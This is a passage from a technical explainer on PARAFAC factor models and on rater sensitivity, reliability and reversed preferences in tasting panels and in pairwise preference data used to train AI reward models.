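In practice, the analyst doesn't know the attribute loadings either. Suppose they start by guessing that both are 1. The denominator is then 4, and the three raters get loadings of 1.5, 0.75 and −1.5. The next regression estimates the attribute loadings as 1.33 for correctness and 0.67 for coherence. The model now fits every score exactly, because 1.33 × 1.5 = 2 and 0.67 × 1.5 = 1. Real data contain errors and usually need more factors, so the procedure can take many rounds.

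With several factors, step 4 is a multiple regression, which finds all of a rater's loadings together. Bro notes in a set of lecture slides that the method can also handle missing scores, but it can't compensate for uninformative ones. If a rater sees only middling outputs, the denominator in the loading calculation is near zero, so a small error in the scores can produce a large error in the loading.

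No step can make the fit worse, but the procedure may not find the best solution. Kolda and Bader warn that the result can depend heavily on the starting guess. Analysts usually start from many different guesses and keep the solution with the smallest residuals. If several runs produce the same loadings, the analyst can have more confidence in them.

### What the data can fix

Two sets of loadings fit the example equally well. In one, the attributes have loadings of 1 and 0.5 and the raters 2, 1 and −2. In the other, the attributes have 1.33 and 0.67 and the raters 1.5, 0.75 and −1.5. In general, an analyst can multiply the output, attribute and rater loadings on a factor by any three numbers whose product is 1 without changing the predictions. A common convention scales each factor's output loadings so that their squares sum to 1, and does the same for the attribute loadings. The rater loadings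 then become 3.16, 1.58 and −3.16. Rater 1 is twice as sensitive as rater 2 under every convention, and only such ratios are identifiable.

The sign is arbitrary too. Reversing the signs of all the attribute and rater loadings changes the raters' values to −2, −1 and 2 without changing the fit, and rater 3 still has the opposite sign from the other two.

The blending of factors that principal component analysis allows is usually impossible in PARAFAC. Kruskal proved in 1977 that the solution is unique, apart from the scale, sign and order of the factors, if

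$$k_a + k_b + k_c \geq 2R + 2$$

The three numbers on the left are the k-ranks of the output, attribute and rater loadings. The rater loadings form a table with one column per factor, and their k-rank is the largest $k$ for which every set of $k$ columns is linearly independent, meaning that no column in the set is a weighted sum of the others. If two columns are proportional, the k-rank is only 1.

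With two factors, the right-hand side is 6 and no k-rank can exceed 2, so all three must equal 2. Suppose instead that every rater weighs the two factors in the same ratio, so that $c_{k2} = \lambda c_{k1}$ for some number $\lambda$. Then $k_c = 1$, the sum is at most 5 and the condition fails. ten Berge and Sidiropoulos (2002), in *On uniqueness in CANDECOMP/PARAFAC*, show why this ruins uniqueness. Leaving out the residual, the model becomes

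$$x_{ijk} = c_{k1}(a_{i1}b_{j1} + \lambda a_{i2}b_{j2})$$

The part in brackets is the same for every rater, so each rater's table of outputs by attributes is the same table scaled up or down. The data therefore contain no more information about the factors than one averaged table would.

A small example makes the problem concrete. Two raters score two outputs on accuracy and style. The first output is accurate, the second is stylish, and both raters give this table (before centring, to keep the numbers simple):

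| | Accuracy | Style |
|---|---|---|
| First output | 1 | 0 |
| Second output | 0 | 1 |

One explanation is an accuracy factor and a style factor. Another is a general quality factor, which adds 0.5 to every cell, and a contrast factor, which adds 0.5 to the two cells containing a 1 and subtracts 0.5 from the other two. Both reproduce the table exactly. Now suppose a third rater cares twice as much about accuracy, and gives the first output a 2 for accuracy but otherwise gives the same scores. The first explanation still works, with a loading of 2 on accuracy and 1 on style. The second fails because each of its factors always adds the same amount to both diagonal cells, which now contain a 2 and a 1. The third rater's different priorities therefore make the factors identifiable.

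Ten Berge and Sidiropoulos show that Kruskal's condition is both necessary and sufficient for uniqueness when the model has two or three factors. With four or more, a solution can be unique even when the condition fails. A one-factor model never meets the condition, because its k-ranks add up to at most 3 and the condition requires at least 4, but Harshman proved separately that its solution is unique. *Border rank=rank for Kruskal tensors and a Kruskal's theorem for skew decompositions* (2026) gives a new, geometric proof of Kruskal's theorem.

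According to *Partial uniqueness in CANDECOMP/PARAFAC* (ten Berge, 2004), real analyses almost always meet the condition because they use few factors. But with noisy data, estimated loadings are almost never exactly proportional, so the condition can hold even when raters differ only by chance. The solution is then mathematically unique, but changing a few scores might produce quite different factors.

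Training a panel can therefore make its factors harder to identify. Bro, Engelsen and Nørgaard (2012) analysed cheese scores from eight assessors and found that three patterns among the cheeses and attributes all corresponded to a single pattern among the assessors. They took this as a sign of a good, well-trained panel, whose members ideally behave like replicates. But PARAFAC cannot separate the factors when the raters are replicates. It works best when raters agree on what the factors are but weight them differently.

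### How many factors

Kolda and Bader describe the usual way to choose the number of factors, which is to fit models with one, two, three and more factors until one is good enough. Each extra factor improves the fit or leaves it unchanged, so the fit alone can't determine the right number when the data contain errors. Adding a factor can also change every rater's loading on the first factor, and so their apparent sensitivity to it, because, unlike in principal component analysis, the best one-factor solution need not be part of the best two-factor solution.

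Bro and Kiers developed a check called core consistency. The analyst keeps the fitted loadings but lets each output factor combine with every attribute factor and every rater factor. With two factors there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. If PARAFAC is right, the two matching combinations have a weight of 1 and the other six a weight of 0. Helwig, in *corcondia*, the documentation for a program that performs the check, gives the formula

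$$100 \times \left(1 - \frac{\sum (G - S)^2}{R}\right)$$

where $G$ stands for the estimated weights and $S$ for the ideal ones. If a single weight is 0.5 instead of 0, the result is 87.5. If two weights are 1 instead of 0, the result is 0, and the analyst would normally try fewer factors. Halberg, Bevilacqua and Rinnan (2023), in *Is core consistency a too conservative diagnostic?*, raise the possibility that the check is too strict for foods with many fluorescent compounds, so a low value doesn't prove that a factor is spurious.

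Harshman suggested using uniqueness to choose the number of factors. In simulated data, he found that solutions stopped being unique when he extracted too many factors. If different starting guesses lead to equally good fits with different loadings, there may be one factor too many. This test isn't reliable either, because Ten Berge found exactly six solutions for 5 × 3 × 3 tables that five factors fit perfectly, even though five was the correct number of factors.

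### Solutions that run away

Sometimes there is no best solution to find. Kolda and Bader give an algebraic example, which here becomes two raters, two outputs and two attributes. Rater 1 gives a 1 to the first output on the second attribute and to the second output on the first attribute, and 0 otherwise. Rater 2 gives a 1 only to the first output on the first attribute. An exact fit requires three factors, but two factors can come as close as one likes:

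| Rater 1's loadings | Rater 2's loadings | Sum of squared residuals |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and −10 | 1 and 0 | 0.0301 |
| 100 and −100 | 1 and 0 | 0.0003 |
| 1,000 and −1,000 | 1 and 0 | 0.000003 |

In this degenerate solution, the two factors become almost identical and nearly cancel each other, while their loadings grow without limit. Anyone who read the bottom row as sensitivity would conclude that rater 1 was a thousand times as sensitive as rater 2 to the first factor, although rater 1 never gave a score above 1. Stegeman and De Lathauwer (2011), in *Are diverging CP components always nearly proportional?*, proved that when two or three factors diverge in this way, they become proportional in all but exceptional cases.

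Such solutions also occur with data from real panels. Bro, Engelsen and Nørgaard (2012), in *Når PARAFAC ikke virker* ("When PARAFAC doesn't work"), fitted three factors to data from the 2008 paper that proposed the model family, in which eight assessors scored 30 cheese samples on 23 attributes. Two of the factors almost cancelled each other, which left in effect a one-factor model. In their experience, the problem never arises with data that follow the model well but is more common with tasting data.

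To catch the problem early, they monitor the congruence between each pair of factors, which is like a correlation but without subtracting the mean. A value of −1 means the two factors are mirror images. They usually step in when the congruence reaches about −0.85 and keeps falling during fitting. They suggest changing the number of factors, dropping less important attributes, rescaling the data or using a different model.

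Tucker3, the alternative they tried on the cheese data, lets every output factor combine with every attribute and rater factor. It didn't degenerate, but its solution isn't unique, so the analyst loses the main advantage of PARAFAC. Another remedy is to require every loading to be zero or positive. *Nonnegative approximations of nonnegative tensors* (2009) proves that such a model always has a best solution. But a rater who uses a factor backwards needs a negative loading, so the constraint would hide the inconsistency that the analyst is looking for.

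### Centring and rescaling

Before fitting, the analyst usually subtracts each rater's average score on each attribute, which removes severity. After centring, rater A from the earlier example and the harsher rater E both have scores of −2, 0 and 2. Subtracting a single overall average from everyone's scores would leave E a point below A, and the model might use a factor to represent that difference. Anyone who wants to study severity should record the raters' averages first.

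Centring works properly only if everyone scores the same outputs. If A had scored only the middle and best outputs, A's scores of 4 and 6 would become −1 and 1, and the middle output would appear below average. Subtracting A's mean would have removed part of the outputs' quality along with A's severity.

Rescaling is riskier because it can remove differences in sensitivity. Some analysts divide each rater's scores by their standard deviation so that all raters have equal variance. In the fitting example, the standard deviations over the six scores are 1.29, 0.65 and 1.29. Dividing by them changes the loadings from 2, 1 and −2 to 1.55, 1.55 and −1.55. Rater 3 still opposes the others, but raters 1 and 2 now appear equally sensitive.

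With several factors, rescaling removes some differences between raters but leaves others. A rater with loadings of 2 and 1 on two factors becomes identical to a rater with loadings of 1 and 0.5, but remains different from one with loadings of 1 and 2. When scores contain error, the rescaled values also mix sensitivity with error. Suppose quality contributes a standard deviation of 2 to one rater's scores and 1 to another's, and both have an error standard deviation of 1. After rescaling, the contributions of quality are 0.89 and 0.71, so a two-to-one difference in sensitivity has shrunk to about 1.3 to one.

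Rescaling can prevent a rater who spreads scores widely from dominating the solution, because least squares gives the most weight to the largest deviations. The chapter *Data preprocessing and the extended PARAFAC model* treats rescaling as a way to change how much influence each part of the data has. An analyst who rescales for this reason can save the standard deviations and multiply the rater loadings by them afterwards. In the example, 1.55 × 1.29 restores rater 1's loading of 2.

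Rescaling the attributes does less harm, as long as all raters share one divisor for each attribute. A rater whose correctness scores are spread twice as widely as another's will still have twice the spread afterwards. It is safer to centre the data before scaling it. Eigenvector's *Advanced Preprocessing*, a software guide that draws on work by Bro and Smilde, warns that centring tends to disturb earlier scaling. Scaling the raters or attributes doesn't disturb centring over the outputs.

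Centring over the raters as well would subtract the panel's average from every score, so each loading would measure a rater's distance from the average rater. Raters with loadings of 2, 1 and −2 would have 1.67, 0.67 and −2.33 instead. These values can help identify unusual raters but no longer measure sensitivity. Romano and colleagues fitted PARAFAC to the interactions between assessor and milk, which also exclude what the panel has in common. The two most extreme of the nine assessors in that analysis also had the highest and lowest slopes when the researchers applied the assessor model to the main factor.

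### The Copenhagen milk study

The University of Copenhagen's study of spring and autumn milk is an example of PARAFAC applied to a trained panel. The milk came from Holstein-Friesian and Jersey cows on seven farms. The spring panel scored six samples on 12 attributes. The autumn panel, which included some different people, used 16 attributes. Romano and colleagues fitted two factors to each season's scores.

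The assessors agreed on the direction of the first factor but differed in strength, with loadings from 0.1 to 0.6 in spring and from 0.2 to 0.65 in autumn.

The second factor, on which the spring panel split into two groups, is harder to interpret. The researchers called the negative autumn loadings disagreement, but none was lower than −0.1, while other assessors' loadings were as high as about 0.6. Loadings so close to zero could equally belong to assessors who hardly noticed the second factor.

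The researchers judged that the autumn panel had performed better, with a larger group of good assessors, but they couldn't tell whether training or different milk was the cause. They also used a related method to predict two measures of milk production from the panel's scores. The spring scores predicted neither measure, while the autumn scores predicted one slightly and the other clearly, though the four extra attributes may have helped.

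The researchers also applied the autumn model to the spring data and compared its residuals with those from a model fitted directly to spring. The residuals for the milk samples were not very different, so they concluded that the two experiments had a similar structure. This evidence is about the panel as a whole and doesn't show that individual assessors' loadings carried over.

Conclusions about the raters rest on only nine people and conclusions about the factors on only six milks, even though the spring table has 6 × 12 × 9 = 648 cells and the two-factor model has only 54 loadings. With so few milks from two breeds, the first factor could largely reflect the difference between Jersey and Holstein-Friesian milk. Nine raters plotted by their loadings can also fall into two groups by chance.

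The researchers give no margins of error for the loadings. They could estimate them by refitting the model to many resampled versions of the data, as Bro does 100 times with chemical measurements in the lecture slides. If the two spring groups disappeared whenever one milk or one assessor was left out, the split would mean little. The researchers also don't describe how they centred or scaled the scores, which affects how far the loadings measure sensitivity.

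The study shows that PARAFAC can reveal differences among trained assessors that an average would hide. Its most convincing result is the agreement in direction on the first factor, because this held for all nine assessors in both seasons. The study can't show whether a sensitive assessor stays sensitive, because the panel's membership changed and the researchers didn't track the people who took part twice.

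## What is lost when raters choose between two answers

The Copenhagen assessors scored a dozen or more attributes of every milk. Most AI feedback is a single choice between two answers, which reveals less about the rater. Sensitivity and error are combined in one number, the choices don't show which end of the quality scale is good, and there are no scores for separate attributes. Repeated choices, graded answers and extra assumptions can restore some of this information.

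### Sensitivity and error merge

Suppose one answer is better than another by $d$ units. A rater with sensitivity $s$ perceives a difference of $sd$ plus an error, and chooses the better answer if the total is above zero. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$P(\text{chooses the better answer}) = P(sd + e > 0) = \Phi\left(\frac{sd}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point $z$ standard deviations above its mean. Sensitivity and error appear only as a ratio, so doubling both changes nothing.

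| Rater | $s$ | $\sigma$ | Chooses the better answer, $d = 0.5$ | Chooses the better answer, $d = 1$ | Makes the same choice twice, $d = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 2 | 2 | 69% | 84% | 73% |
| H | 1 | 1 | 69% | 84% | 73% |
| J | 2 | 1 | 84% | 98% | 96% |

The last column assumes that the errors on the two occasions are independent. G then picks the better answer both times with probability 0.84 × 0.84 and the worse one both times with probability 0.16 × 0.16, so the probability that G makes the same choice both times is 0.73. If G and H gave scores, G's would be spread twice as widely as H's and would vary twice as much between occasions, but no number of choices between two answers can reveal this difference.

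Nonyane and Theobald use the precision, $s/\sigma$, to measure overall discriminating ability. Choices can show that J discriminates better than G, but not that J's steadiness is the reason. A developer who finds a low ratio doesn't know whether the rater overlooks differences in quality or notices them but judges erratically.

Choices do have some advantages over scores. A severe rater marks both answers down equally, so severity cancels out. A rater who sees differences clearly but avoids the ends of the scale makes the same choices as one who uses the whole scale.

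Even the ratio can be hard to estimate. At a difference of 1, a rater with a ratio of 3 picks the better answer 99.9 percent of the time, and a rater with a ratio of 10 does so practically always. Telling these raters apart requires pairs with a smaller difference. If a rater never picks the worse answer, the best-fitting ratio is infinite, which is as implausible as the error variances of zero in the tasting data.

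If the pairs vary in difficulty, choices can also help to separate low sensitivity from carelessness. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, compare two ways of adding an unreliable rater to the Bradley–Terry formula. One multiplies the reward difference by a number for each rater. The other, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2013 under the name Crowd-BT, assumes that a rater reports the choice the formula predicts with probability $q$ and the opposite choice otherwise. Here are three raters on a close pair and a clear one:

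| Rater | Chooses the better answer, reward difference 1 | Chooses the better answer, reward difference 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the Bradley–Terry formula | 73% | 99% |
| Half as sensitive | 62% | 92% |
| Reverses 23.5% of choices ($q = 0.765$) | 62% | 76% |

The two unreliable raters look the same on close pairs, so a developer whose pairs are all close can't tell them apart. On clear pairs, the insensitive rater does much better, while the careless one keeps making mistakes.

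### What repeated and graded choices add

The error in the formula includes everything that shared quality doesn't explain. This includes momentary effects, such as a lapse of attention, and lasting personal reactions to a particular pair, such as a dislike of one answer's tone. A single choice depends only on the total error, but if the rater judges the same pair again, only the lasting reaction will affect the second choice in the same way as the first.

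Three raters can each have a sensitivity of 1 and a total error variance of 1 but differ in where their error comes from. When the two answers differ by 1, all three choose the better one 84 percent of the time.

| Source of the error | Better answer both times | Worse answer both times | Different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All momentary | 70.8% | 2.5% | 26.7% |
| Half momentary, half lasting taste | 74.5% | 6.3% | 19.2% |
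| All lasting taste | 84.1% | 15.9% | 0% |

With enough repeated pairs, an analyst can use the last column to work out what share of the error is lasting. That share affects whether it is worth asking a rater the same question again. Asking the first rater several times and taking the most frequent choice would bring the result closer to the shared standard. The third rater would give the same answer every time, so repetition would waste money. Repeats can't recover $s$, because doubling the sensitivity, the taste and the momentary error together would leave every number in the table unchanged.

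Grades give more information than a choice alone. Suppose raters can also call an answer "much better", and do so when they perceive a difference above 2. At a quality difference of 1, rater G perceives 2 on average and says "much better" half the time. Rater H perceives 1 on average, with an error of 1, and says it only 16 percent of the time. The grades seem to distinguish the two raters.

They have done so only because both raters use the same cutoff. If H says "much better" whenever the perceived difference is above 1, H also says it half the time and again matches G exactly. From grades we can tell how large a difference in quality a rater needs before calling an answer much better, but not whether a rater who needs a large difference perceives less or is more cautious about saying so. Scores have the same limitation, as we saw with raters who use a narrow range.

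Assuming that all raters share one set of cutoffs would remove the ambiguity, but this is risky when groups of annotators use the grades differently, as those from Wang and colleagues' two vendors did. Grades are still useful without the assumption, because a very precise rater who almost always picks the better answer may still divide the pairs into "better" and "much better", which provides information that choices alone lack.

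### Which end of the scale is good

Because $\sigma$ now stands for the error, the formulas below write out the logistic function by name. With one number $\beta_k$ for each rater, the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

$$P(\text{rater } k \text{ prefers } A \text{ to } B) = \operatorname{logistic}\big(\beta_k(r_A - r_B)\big)$$

The size of $\beta_k$ corresponds to the ratio of sensitivity to error, and a negative sign means the rater tends to choose the answer with the lower reward. Reversing the sign of every reward and every $\beta_k$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel.

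Suppose two raters prefer A to B 73 percent of the time and a third does so 27 percent of the time. One explanation is that A's reward is 1 point higher and the raters have values of 1, 1 and −1. Another is that B's reward is 1 point higher and the values are −1, −1 and 1. Collecting more choices of the same kind would never show which explanation is correct.

Scores have this symmetry too, but an analyst with scores on several attributes may be able to check one of them, such as correctness, against an outside standard. A single overall choice often can't be checked this way. If the analyst mistakenly used the reversed rewards, a chatbot trained on them would learn to give the answers that most people rejected.

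An analyst can fix the sign in three ways. They can require every $\beta_k$ to be positive, which rules out reversed raters. They can include some pairs whose better answer is known. Or they can assume that most raters judge in the right direction and start the fitting from that assumption. Crowd-BT used pairs with known answers to set its starting values, whereas Shejole and colleagues wanted to avoid the cost of such pairs.

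### Estimating rewards and competence together

Shejole and colleagues call $\beta_k$ the rater's competence and let it run from −1 to 1. A rater at 1 follows the Bradley–Terry formula, a rater at 0 chooses at random, and a rater at −1 reverses the formula. The scale is arbitrary, as it is for PARAFAC loadings, so after each round of fitting they centre the rewards on zero, rescale them to a standard size, and adjust the competences to match.

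Their method sets every competence to 0.8 at the start. It then alternates between estimating rewards from the competences and competences from the rewards, much like the alternating procedure for PARAFAC. Competence estimates come from the formula

$$\beta_k = \frac{\sum_i d_i}{2\sum_i \kappa_i d_i^2}, \qquad \kappa_i = \frac{\tanh(\eta_i/2)}{2\eta_i}$$

The sums run over the rater's comparisons. The difference $d_i$ is the current reward of the chosen item minus that of the rejected one, so it is negative when the rater picks the item with the lower reward. The weight $\kappa_i$ depends on $\eta_i$, which is the previous competence multiplied by $d_i$. The weight is 0.25 when the two items have equal current rewards and shrinks as the model's prediction becomes more certain. These weights turn a difficult logistic problem into a series of weighted averages and linear equations.

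Suppose a rater compares four pairs whose rewards differ by 1, and picks the better item in three. The numerator is 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2. With a starting competence of 0.8, each weight is 0.237, so the new estimate is 2/(2 × 4 × 0.237) = 1.05. Repeating the step brings the estimate to 1.10, where the logistic formula gives a 75 percent chance of picking the better item. A rater who picked the better item in only one of the four pairs would get −1.10.

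Four comparisons are very weak evidence for either value. The researchers therefore pull each estimate towards zero, which has less effect the more comparisons a rater has made. With their default setting, the rater who was right three times out of four gets about 0.5 instead of 1.10. A rater who was right 30 times out of 40 gets 0.97. A competence near zero can therefore mean that the rater guesses or has judged only a few pairs.

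Once the competences are fixed, the rewards have a unique solution if a chain of comparisons links every item to every other. If some workers compared only poems and the rest compared only recipes, the method could not put the poems and recipes on the same scale.

The researchers also prove a stronger result, but its conditions are hard to meet. All rewards must lie between −0.1 and 0.1, so even a perfect rater would choose the best item over the worst only 55 percent of the time. The number of comparisons must also exceed a large multiple of $MK$, the number of workers times the number of items. At the accuracy the theorem requires, the bound in the proof puts this multiple in the millions. But the proof assumes that no worker's comparisons form a loop, such as A with B, B with C and C with A. Without loops, a worker can make at most $K - 1$ comparisons, so all the workers together make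 fewer than $MK$, which seems to contradict the requirement for many more. Even if both conditions could hold, the theorem guarantees only that each round ends close to the best solution for that round, not that the final rewards are the true ones.

The practical evidence is better. In FaceAge, one of the two real data sets, 4,091 workers made 250,249 comparisons of 9,150 photographs and said which person was older. Judged against the true ages, the ordinary Bradley–Terry model put 79.01 percent of pairs in the right order and the new method 79.21 percent. The small gain is not surprising, because the creators of the data set had already removed workers who failed on pairs with large age gaps. On 472 reading passages, which 624 workers compared for difficulty, the new method raised accuracy from 68.0 to 69.6 percent, and Crowd-BT reached 70.0 percent. The new method and Crowd-BT model unreliability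 differently, but their results are too close to show which describes people better.

The method makes a larger difference when many raters are bad. The researchers added artificial raters to FaceAge who chose at random, always favoured one side of the screen, or reversed the true answer. With up to 44 percent of such raters, the models with signed competences held up best, while the ordinary model got much worse. But in simulations without any raters who reversed the answer, the ordinary model did better when comparisons were scarce, because it had far fewer numbers to estimate. A developer with sparse data and few such raters could therefore lose accuracy by estimating everyone's competence.

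These results don't test whether the method ranks items in the right direction. The researchers report that starting all the competences at a negative value works as well as starting them at the matching positive value. A negative start should reverse every reward, so accuracy on FaceAge should fall from 79 percent to about 21. The evaluation presumably ignores the direction of the ranking, but a developer can't ignore it.

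### Raters who choose the opposite

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, study the direction problem in robot control. Raters compare two recordings of a simulated robot, and a neural network learns a reward from their choices. Each rater has a trust value that plays the same role as $\beta_k$. If it is positive, the network learns from the rater's choices as given. If it is near zero, the choices have almost no influence, and if it is negative, the network learns from the opposite of each choice.

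A trust value changes according to whether the rater agrees with the current reward, so the starting point is crucial. The researchers set the reward to zero for every recording and give all raters equal trust. In the first update everyone has equal influence, and the reward moves in the direction that most raters favour. Raters who agree with it then gain trust, random raters drift towards zero, and those who consistently disagree become negative. The researchers compared this with a start from large random rewards, over 200 runs each:

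| Raters | Right direction, rewards start at zero | Right direction, large random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

When the method starts from zero, it always follows the majority, whether or not the majority is right. The researchers then tried all 66 possible mixes of reliable, random and reversed raters in a group of ten. The method found the right direction in about 99 percent of runs when reliable raters outnumbered reversed ones. It did little better than chance when the two were equal in number, and usually chose the wrong direction when reversed raters outnumbered reliable ones. Random raters hardly affected the outcome, so three reliable raters out of ten can be enough if only two are reversed.

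The data must also determine how the raters' trust values compare. If rater 1 compares only recordings A and B, and rater 2 compares only B and C, doubling rater 1's trust and halving the difference in reward between A and B changes no prediction, so the two raters' trust values can't be compared. Hosseini and colleagues prove that this can't happen if a chain of comparisons links all the recordings and a chain of shared pairs links all the raters, with the two recordings in each shared pair differing in reward. The rewards and trust values are then unique apart from a common scale, the overall sign and a constant added to every reward.

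PRISM fails the second condition, since no two of its participants judged the same item. The researchers' own robot experiments also fail it, since each rater labels separate pairs. The shared network connects the raters in those experiments, because learning from one rater's choices also changes the predicted rewards for recordings that other raters saw. The theorem doesn't cover this case, and how well this connection works depends on how similar the recordings are.

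The new method worked well in the simulations. In a task where a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, with three reliable raters and one reversed, robots trained with this method succeeded about 85 percent of the time. The success rate stayed near zero with PEBBLE, an existing method that treats all raters equally. A reversed rater could even be more useful than a random one, because reversed choices contain information that the network can use once it learns to invert them. In a walking task with two reliable raters, two random ones and a fifth whose type varied, average performance with 500 comparisons was 533 points when the fifth rater was reversed and 263 when that rater was random.

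All these raters were computer programs, and the reversed ones applied the true reward with a minus sign. Real people are unlikely to reverse their choices so consistently. When the researchers simulated a rater who reversed only some choices, the trust value was near zero or slightly positive, so the method mostly ignored that rater. A person who gives lower marks to accurate answers but likes good style, as rater 4 did in the earlier two-factor example, would be reversed on some pairs and reliable on others, so no single trust value can describe them.

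Reversing a rater's choices also assumes that a dissenting rater is wrong. If most raters like long answers and one sincerely prefers short ones, a negative trust value would count each of that rater's choices as another vote for long answers. This may be reasonable for a robot with a defined task, but a chatbot that serves people with different tastes would be trained against the minority's preferences.

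### One choice covers every quality

Describing a rater who is reversed on one quality but not on another requires several factors. Some methods for personalising chatbots do estimate several factors from overall choices. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, start from 4,096 numbers that an existing reward model computes from a prompt and an answer. They combine these into a small number of basis rewards, which all raters share, and give each rater a weight on every basis. For rater $u$, prompt $x$ and answer $y$, the reward is

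$$r_u(x, y) = e(x,y)^\top V w_u$$

where $e(x,y)$ holds the 4,096 numbers, the table $V$ turns them into basis rewards, and $w_u$ contains the rater's weights. The difference between two answers' rewards then goes into the Bradley–Terry formula.

It would be natural to read $w_u$ as a list of sensitivities, but its entries are not unique. For any invertible square table $M$,

$$e(x,y)^\top V w_u = e(x,y)^\top (VM)(M^{-1}w_u)$$

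The new basis rewards $VM$ and the new weights $M^{-1}w_u$ predict exactly the same choices as the original ones. Principal component analysis allows the same blending. PARAFAC can usually rule it out because the attributes add a third set of loadings, but when raters make a single overall choice, there are loadings only for raters and answers.

Bose and colleagues require each rater's weights to be zero or positive and to add up to 1. This excludes many blends, but not all. With two basis rewards, accuracy and style, an accurate but clumsy answer might have a value of 2 for accuracy and 0 for style.

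| | First description | Second description |
|---|---|---|
| First basis | Accuracy | 60% accuracy, 40% style |
| Second basis | Style | 40% accuracy, 60% style |
| Rater 1's weights | 0.6 and 0.4 | 1 and 0 |
| Rater 2's weights | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0 and 1 |
| Rater 1's reward for the answer | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Rater 2's reward for the answer | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Both descriptions obey the rules, but the two raters differ only in emphasis in the first and seem to have nothing in common in the second. Having raters with extreme weights doesn't solve the problem either, because the bases can also move further apart. If the first basis becomes 1.5 times accuracy minus 0.5 times style, and the second becomes 1.5 times style minus 0.5 times accuracy, a rater who cares only about accuracy has weights of 0.75 and 0.25.

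The rule that weights add up to 1 also hides overall sensitivity. A rater who responds half as strongly as another to everything can't have weights half as large. The model can represent this rater only if some combination of the basis rewards is flat, so that part of the weight has no effect. Because weights can't be negative, representing a rater with reversed preferences requires basis rewards that point in opposite directions.

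An analyst can still compare raters through their predicted rewards, which don't depend on the choice of $M$. Under both descriptions in the table, rater 1 values the accurate answer 1.5 times as much as rater 2 does. The analyst can only compare differences in reward between answers to the same prompt, because any part of the reward that depends only on the prompt cancels out.

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, use a similar model and state that its factors are not unique. They found that either the weights or the basis rewards tended to become very large, which harmed the results, and they prevented this by penalising the sum of the squared weights. The penalty controls the scale but does not prevent the blending, because a rotation can change the weights without changing the penalty. For example, a rotation can turn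 weights of 3 and 4 into weights of 5 and 0, and the squares of both pairs sum to 25.

Non-unique weights don't harm prediction. On PRISM, LoRe predicted 71.0 percent of held-out choices by raters who weren't in its training data, using fewer than four examples from each on average, compared with 61.0 percent for a single shared reward. For 20 new raters of Reddit summaries, the figures were 66.7 and 64.3 percent. With only about ten choices from each new person, Shenfeld and colleagues produced answers that people preferred to the standard answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o 67 percent of the time. These results suggest that people's tastes have some common structure, but they don't show that the first basis represents accuracy or that a rater with a large weight on it is especially sensitive to accuracy. With four examples and 2 to 50 bases, individual weights would be very uncertain even if they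 were unique.

### A third dimension from prompts

Attributes are not the only possible third dimension. Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals*, apply PARAFAC to a table of AI systems, prompts and raters. Their aim is to find out how well each system handles each prompt without paying for many human judgments. The model is

$$\Psi_{ijk} = \sum_{f=1}^{R} \theta_{if}\, a_{jf}\, \gamma_{kf}$$

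Here $\Psi_{ijk}$ is the quality of system $i$'s answer to prompt $j$, as perceived by rater $k$. The system loading $\theta_{if}$ measures the system's level of skill $f$, the prompt loading $a_{jf}$ measures how much the prompt requires that skill, and the rater loading $\gamma_{kf}$ measures how much that skill matters to the rater.

The raters give scores or graded comparisons, not values of $\Psi$, so the model needs a link between the two. It places ordered cutoffs along a line, as in the "much better" example. For a comparison, $\Delta$ is the second system's quality minus the first's, and the probability of a grade no higher than $y$ is

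$$P(Y \leq y) = \operatorname{logistic}(c_{y+1} - \Delta)$$

where $c_{y+1}$ is the cutoff above grade $y$. Suppose there are three grades, "worse", "tie" and "better", with cutoffs at −1 and 1, and that the second system leads by 0.5. The probability of "worse" is logistic(−1.5), or 18 percent. The probability of "worse" or "tie" is logistic(0.5), or 62 percent, which leaves 44 percent for a tie and 38 percent for "better". When a rater scores one answer at a time, $\Delta$ is simply $\Psi$, so the model can combine scores and comparisons.

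Each rater has their own cutoffs, but the error is the same size for all raters. A rater's loadings therefore measure sensitivity relative to error, as they would with plain choices between two answers.

The cutoffs can also absorb a preference for one position. Suppose a rater picks the first answer 80 percent of the time when A comes first and 40 percent of the time when B does. Applying the inverse of the logistic function to these rates gives log-odds of 1.39 and −0.41. Their average, 0.49, is the preference for the first position, and half their difference, 0.90, is the preference for A. A developer who always shows the same system first can't separate the two preferences, because that requires data from both orders.

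Language models acting as judges produced most of the ratings. For LMArena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, the researchers gave one small Gemini model twelve roles, including a fact-checker, a copy editor and a friendly conversation partner. Each role both scored answers and compared pairs, making 24 automated raters. A fact-checker and a copy editor attend to different qualities, so these raters partly replace the attributes used in a tasting panel.

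Fitting has two main stages. The first estimates the loadings of the systems, prompts and automated raters from the plentiful automated ratings. The second keeps the system and prompt loadings fixed and uses the human judgments to estimate one set of human loadings and cutoffs. The model treats all humans as a single rater, so it can't show differences between them.

The researchers tested the model on comparisons of image generators, scores for language-model answers and nearly 5,000 LMArena comparisons. It generally predicted held-out human judgments better than models that ignored the automated ratings. With 10 percent of the human judgments, it could distinguish systems within narrow categories of prompts. Its estimates also came close to the average human rating of systems for which it had no human judgments. On LMArena, it estimated that Llama 3.3 70B was better than the generally stronger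 Gemini 2.5 Pro on about 8 percent of prompts and not clearly different on another 24 percent.

Maia Polo and colleagues prove that the factors are unique under certain conditions, but they don't enforce these conditions when fitting the model, because they want good predictions rather than interpretable factors. One of them, Kruskal's condition, requires the three k-ranks to add up to at least 22 with the ten factors they use. The comparisons of image generators involve only four systems, which contribute at most 4, so the prompts and raters would have to contribute 18 out of a possible 19. Comparisons also need a further restriction, because they fix only the differences between systems on the same prompt, so the researchers choose one system as a zero point.

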